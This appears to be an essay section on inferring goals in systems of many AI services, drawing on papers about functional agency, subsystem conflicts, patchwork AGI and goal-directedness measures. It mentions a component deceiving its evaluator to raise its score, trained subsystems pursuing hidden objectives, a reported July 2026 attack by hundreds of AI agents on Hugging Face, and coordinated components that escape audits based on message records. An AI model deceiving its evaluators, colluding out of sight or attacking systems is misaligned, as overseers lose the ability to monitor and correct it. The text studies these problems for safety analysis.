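The main objection to such proposals is that a collection of narrow parts can behave like an agent even if none of the parts does. Reading every message may not reveal this, because each step in a long chain of reasoning can be valid and harmless while the whole chain leads to a harmful plan.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. It attributes "functional agency" to a system that generates actions directed at an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour when that relationship changes. A thermostat does not qualify because its response to temperature is fixed. The conditions apply to a whole system, so one component can supply what another lacks, as the value function did for the language model in SayCan.

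The simplest example from Miehling and colleagues has two agents. The first receives a task from a person, divides it up and gives the second a subtask. Each agent can decide how to reach the goal it is given, but neither sets its own. The pair as a whole does set one of its goals, because the first agent chooses the subtask. Miehling and colleagues argue that as such chains grow longer, the person's original instruction constrains the later subgoals less.

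If each delegation preserved the person's intention 95% of the time and nothing later corrected an error, the intention would survive 10 steps with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and 20 steps with probability of about 36%. These numbers are invented, and the paper reports no experiment that measures the real ones. Losing the original intention also does not give a system a new goal, since the later agents might pursue unrelated subtasks that achieve nothing together.

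In an article for MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski explain why subgoals can conflict with the goal they were meant to serve. A system that builds houses might create a subsystem for stairs. If the subsystem's only objective is to build stairs, it may build them where the house doesn't need any. But a subsystem that has to consider everything that matters about the house is a second house-builder, and the problem is no simpler. The subsystem needs a smaller goal that still refers to the larger one, and nobody has a general method for writing such goals.

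One component can also exploit another. Garrabrant and Demski describe a system in which one part forms beliefs and a second uses those beliefs to evaluate its own performance. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may raise its score by deceiving the first part instead of doing its job. They conclude that designers should aim for a unified system whose parts do not work against each other.

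This advice seems to conflict with Drexler's, since he wants services to compete and criticise one another. The difference is partly in who benefits from the rivalry. Rivalry helps an outside client who is choosing between two services' designs, but it rewards deception when one service controls the information that another uses to judge it. An open agency contains both relationships, because the planners produce the arguments that the evaluators read. Its evaluators therefore need to be able to obtain evidence independently and to remain roughly as capable as the planners they judge.

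MIRI's argument is also partly compatible with building AI as services, because Garrabrant and Demski think the problem may be manageable for subsystems that people design explicitly. They worry more about subsystems that emerge when a training process searches through a huge range of possible programs, because such a subsystem may pursue an objective that only correlated with good scores during training. Dividing a product into services does not prevent this from happening inside one of them.

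*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, extends the concern to agents that belong to different companies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The paper argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that trade skills with each other. Tests of individual agents would then miss the most capable system in existence. The paper proposes that agents deal with each other in controlled markets, with audits, reputations and human oversight. But its hypothesis is mainly about ability, and a network of agents could do almost anything for its customers without favouring any outcome of its own.

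### Drexler's answers

Drexler anticipated much of this objection, and his strongest reply concerns a mathematical result about rational agents. Economists often call an agent rational if its choices meet certain conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such an agent acts as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Their result doesn't imply that a group of such agents maximises anything.

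A well-known voting paradox shows why. Suppose a delivery company has three planning services that each rank three ways of sending a parcel and decide by majority vote.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest delivery | Drone | Van | Bicycle |
| Lowest cost | Van | Bicycle | Drone |
| Least energy | Bicycle | Drone | Van |

Two of the three prefer the drone to the van, two prefer the van to the bicycle, and two prefer the bicycle to the drone. A utility function $u$ for the whole system would need

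$$u(\text{drone})>u(\text{van})>u(\text{bicycle})>u(\text{drone}),$$

which is impossible. Each service has a consistent goal and the group has none. But the company could remove the paradox by adding a coordinating service that weighs speed, cost and energy in a single score. The example refutes the claim that capable parts must form a goal-directed whole, and leaves open how often they do.

Drexler also points out that a client dealing with a group of services, unlike one dealing with a single agent, can ask one service to criticise another's answer, or replace the coordinator and keep the rest. Modelling the group as a single agent leaves out these options.

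His other main reply concerns the subgoals that Bostrom described. Drexler concedes that a large collection of services would tend to preserve itself, improve its technology and acquire resources, because useful software stays in operation and profitable services attract investment. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and compares them to tendencies in an economy. It may sometimes be useful to treat an economy as if it had a will, but that does not show that it could devise and carry out a plan to resist its customers.

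The distinction matters for predicting what happens next. If a collection of services tends to expand because investors fund the profitable ones, a tax on those services should slow the expansion, whereas an agent determined to expand might look for a way to avoid the tax. But the difference may not much interest someone who has already lost a job or a home to the expansion.

Selection can also make tendencies more agent-like. Suppose a company releases 100 versions of a chatbot and keeps the ones with the most users after a year. Each version handles one conversation at a time, but the company is selecting for anything that brings users back, including emotional dependence. Drexler accepts that evolutionary pressure of this kind could produce agents from simpler systems. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, expects harmful interactions among services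 to be routine, and recommends studying when these interactions produce agent-like behaviour. He also warns that people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

By his own account, then, a product described as a collection of services may still have a goal, and someone has to examine the particular collection to find out.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

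The natural way to examine the whole system is to observe what it does. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and investigators had to infer the group's goal. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that inferring a goal from behaviour always requires assumptions that cannot come from the behaviour itself.

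They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, and any pair that satisfies

$$p(R)=\pi$$

explains it perfectly. The returns system from the first section, which gives refunds to angry customers and refuses polite ones, has at least three such explanations.

| Planner | Reward | Why angry customers get refunds |
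|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for refunding an angry customer or refusing a polite one, otherwise 0 | These actions earn the most |
| Indifferent: follows one fixed rule whatever the reward | Always 0 | The rule is built into the planner |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for refunding an angry customer or refusing a polite one, otherwise 0 | These actions earn the least |

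On the third reading, the system's goal is to give refunds to polite people, and it fails every time. No further observation can rule out this absurd-sounding reading, because all three pairs produce the same action in every possible situation.

Experiments don't solve the problem by themselves either. In the first section, we distinguished a system that minimises cost from one that refunds angry customers by raising the cost of a refund from 40 to 60. But we assumed that the system was competent at pursuing its goal. Without that assumption, even if we extend the table to cover every price, the three kinds of explanation will fit the new results as well as they fitted the old ones.

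Replacing the planner with a perfectly rational one, while keeping the reward, would have different effects under each explanation. The first system would behave as before. In the second, no action would score better than any other. The third would start refunding polite customers and refusing angry ones. A developer who inferred the wrong planner and reward could therefore make a system more competent and get the opposite of the behavior they expected.

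Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help much here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, written $K$. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by running one on the other, which takes only a short extra program. For every pair that explains the policy, therefore,

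$$K(p,R)\ge K(\pi)-c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the policy. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But each explanation in the table consists of little more than the policy, with a short instruction such as "reward whatever the policy does". So

$$K(p,R)\le K(\pi)+c'$$

for these three, with another constant $c'$. They are all close to being the simplest explanation possible.

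The explanation people would find most sensible is likely to be more complex. For example, the shop might want to save money but misjudge a few customers. An observer who gives this explanation has to separate the shop's aims from its mistakes, and the policy alone does not contain the information needed to do that. A preference for simplicity would then count against this explanation.

The result holds only up to constants, which for a small system can be larger than the differences between the explanations. Despite this result, people successfully infer each other's goals every day. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do so because they make assumptions, such as that others usually avoid pain and do not consistently act against their own interests. These assumptions work reasonably well between humans because humans are similar. It is much less certain whether they suit a group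 of several hundred AI agents.

### What knowledge of the internal structure adds

An investigator who can read a system's code has evidence beyond the system's behaviour. Suppose the code shows that the returns policy computes the expected costs of a refund and a refusal and picks the cheaper option. The investigator can then rule out the indifferent planner, because the decision depends on the computed costs.

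The code does not quite rule out the anti-rational planner. "Pick the smaller number" could describe a system whose goal is low costs, or one whose goal is high costs and which always chooses badly. The first reading is reasonable because the number measures money leaving the shop, and shop owners generally want to keep their money. That is an assumption about people, but a far weaker one than an observer would need to infer the goal from a list of refunds.

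A system's structure also helps to identify the job of each part. In a program made of routines that call other routines, a lower routine's job is usually to provide what the routine above it requires. Suppose that before each decision, one routine requests from the customer a second photograph that the vision model never uses. On its own, the routine looks like a waste of time. The request is probably a flaw if a higher routine counts the minutes spent on each return, but it serves its purpose if a higher routine collects pictures to train next year's vision model. An investigator who had only the lower routine could not tell these cases apart.

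Routines that evaluate other routines are especially informative because their criteria determine which behaviours the system keeps. If one of them had reviewed the request for the second photograph and kept it, that would be some evidence that the request serves a purpose, though the routine might have kept it only because it rated the waste as too small to fix.

The sceptic's view, that a system's goal is the objective of the component that picks its actions, has a problem here. The routine that sends the request picks that action, and its objective is to get a photograph, but the reason for getting one comes from a higher routine. The sceptic could instead assign the goal to the top routine, which works well for a program with a single top routine. But in an advertising auction or a market of agents from many companies, no routine sits above all the others, and the sceptic may find several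 goals or none.

The structure is also harder to read when training has produced it, because a trained network has no names such as "cost" and "target". A programmer chooses these names, and an investigator can check them against what the program does. Services with separate tasks and readable messages restore some of this information. This is perhaps the best argument for the open agency model as a means to goal transparency, whether or not it keeps agents from emerging.

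### Formal tests and measures

Researchers have also tried to define goal-directedness precisely enough to test for it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. To test for this, an experimenter changes how a system's actions lead to outcomes, lets the system adjust, and checks whether its policy changes. A driver who learns that a road leads into floodwater takes another one, whereas a river flows downhill whether or not this floods a town.

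The answer can depend on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system. If the shop has turned its refund policy into a fixed rule, the rule will not change when angry customers stop escalating their complaints, so it fails the test. But the system passes if it includes the engineers who refit the policy every month. An auditor could therefore classify the same product as either an agent or a tool.

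The method can also identify separate agents within one system. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. They treat the two as agents with different objectives, because the critic adapts to make accurate predictions and the actor adapts to get high ratings. An observer who saw only the final actions might have described the system as one agent seeking reward.

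*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the paper that drew on Daniel Dennett's account of goals, replaces the yes-or-no test with a score. It asks how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by supposing that the system pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For one choice among $n$ actions, the score for a utility function $U$ is

$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log_2\tfrac1n\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta U(s,a)}.$$

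Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action the system took, and $\beta$ sets how reliably an imagined agent pursuing the goal picks the better action. At $\beta=0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost never picks the worse one. With two possible actions, the score runs from 0 bits, when the goal does not help predict the system's actions, to 1 bit, when it predicts every action.

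If its four kinds of case are equally common, the returns system gets these scores before and after the cost of a refund rises from 40 to 60.

| Supposed goal | Score at a cost of 40 | Score at a cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund damaged goods only | 0 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Refund the angry | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| Minimise expected cost | 1 bit | 1 bit |

At the original price, the system shows no sign of pursuing its declared purpose, and the measure does not distinguish between the other two goals. At the higher price, the system refunds only angry customers with damaged goods. Each of the first two goals predicts three of the four decisions, while cost still predicts all four. An auditor who could run this experiment would have a precise reason to prefer cost as the description of the system's goal.

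The measure avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that the planner pursues its goal with some random error. The investigator also has to choose which goals to consider. If the list included a reward for doing whatever the system does, as in the table of planners, every fixed rule would get the highest possible score. A system can also score well for something it pursues only as a means. For example, a company's software might score highly for keeping users online when its real target is advertising revenue, and the two will be hard to tell apart as long as they rise and fall together.

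For a system made of several components, the result depends on which ones the investigator scores together. Imagine two services that guard two warehouses. Each night a hidden schedule sends one service to each warehouse, chosen at random. In its own log, each service goes to either warehouse half the time, so its behaviour looks random and its score is 0 bits. Scored as a pair, they have four possible combinations of destinations and only ever use the two that cover both warehouses. The score for the goal of guarding both is

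$$\log_2\tfrac12-\log_2\tfrac14=1\ \text{bit}.$$

The goal is visible only to somebody who compares the two logs. Ten components form 1,013 possible groups of two or more to check, and 100 components form about $10^{30}$. Records of which components exchange messages can shorten the list considerably, but the shorter list would leave out these two services, which follow the same schedule and never contact each other.
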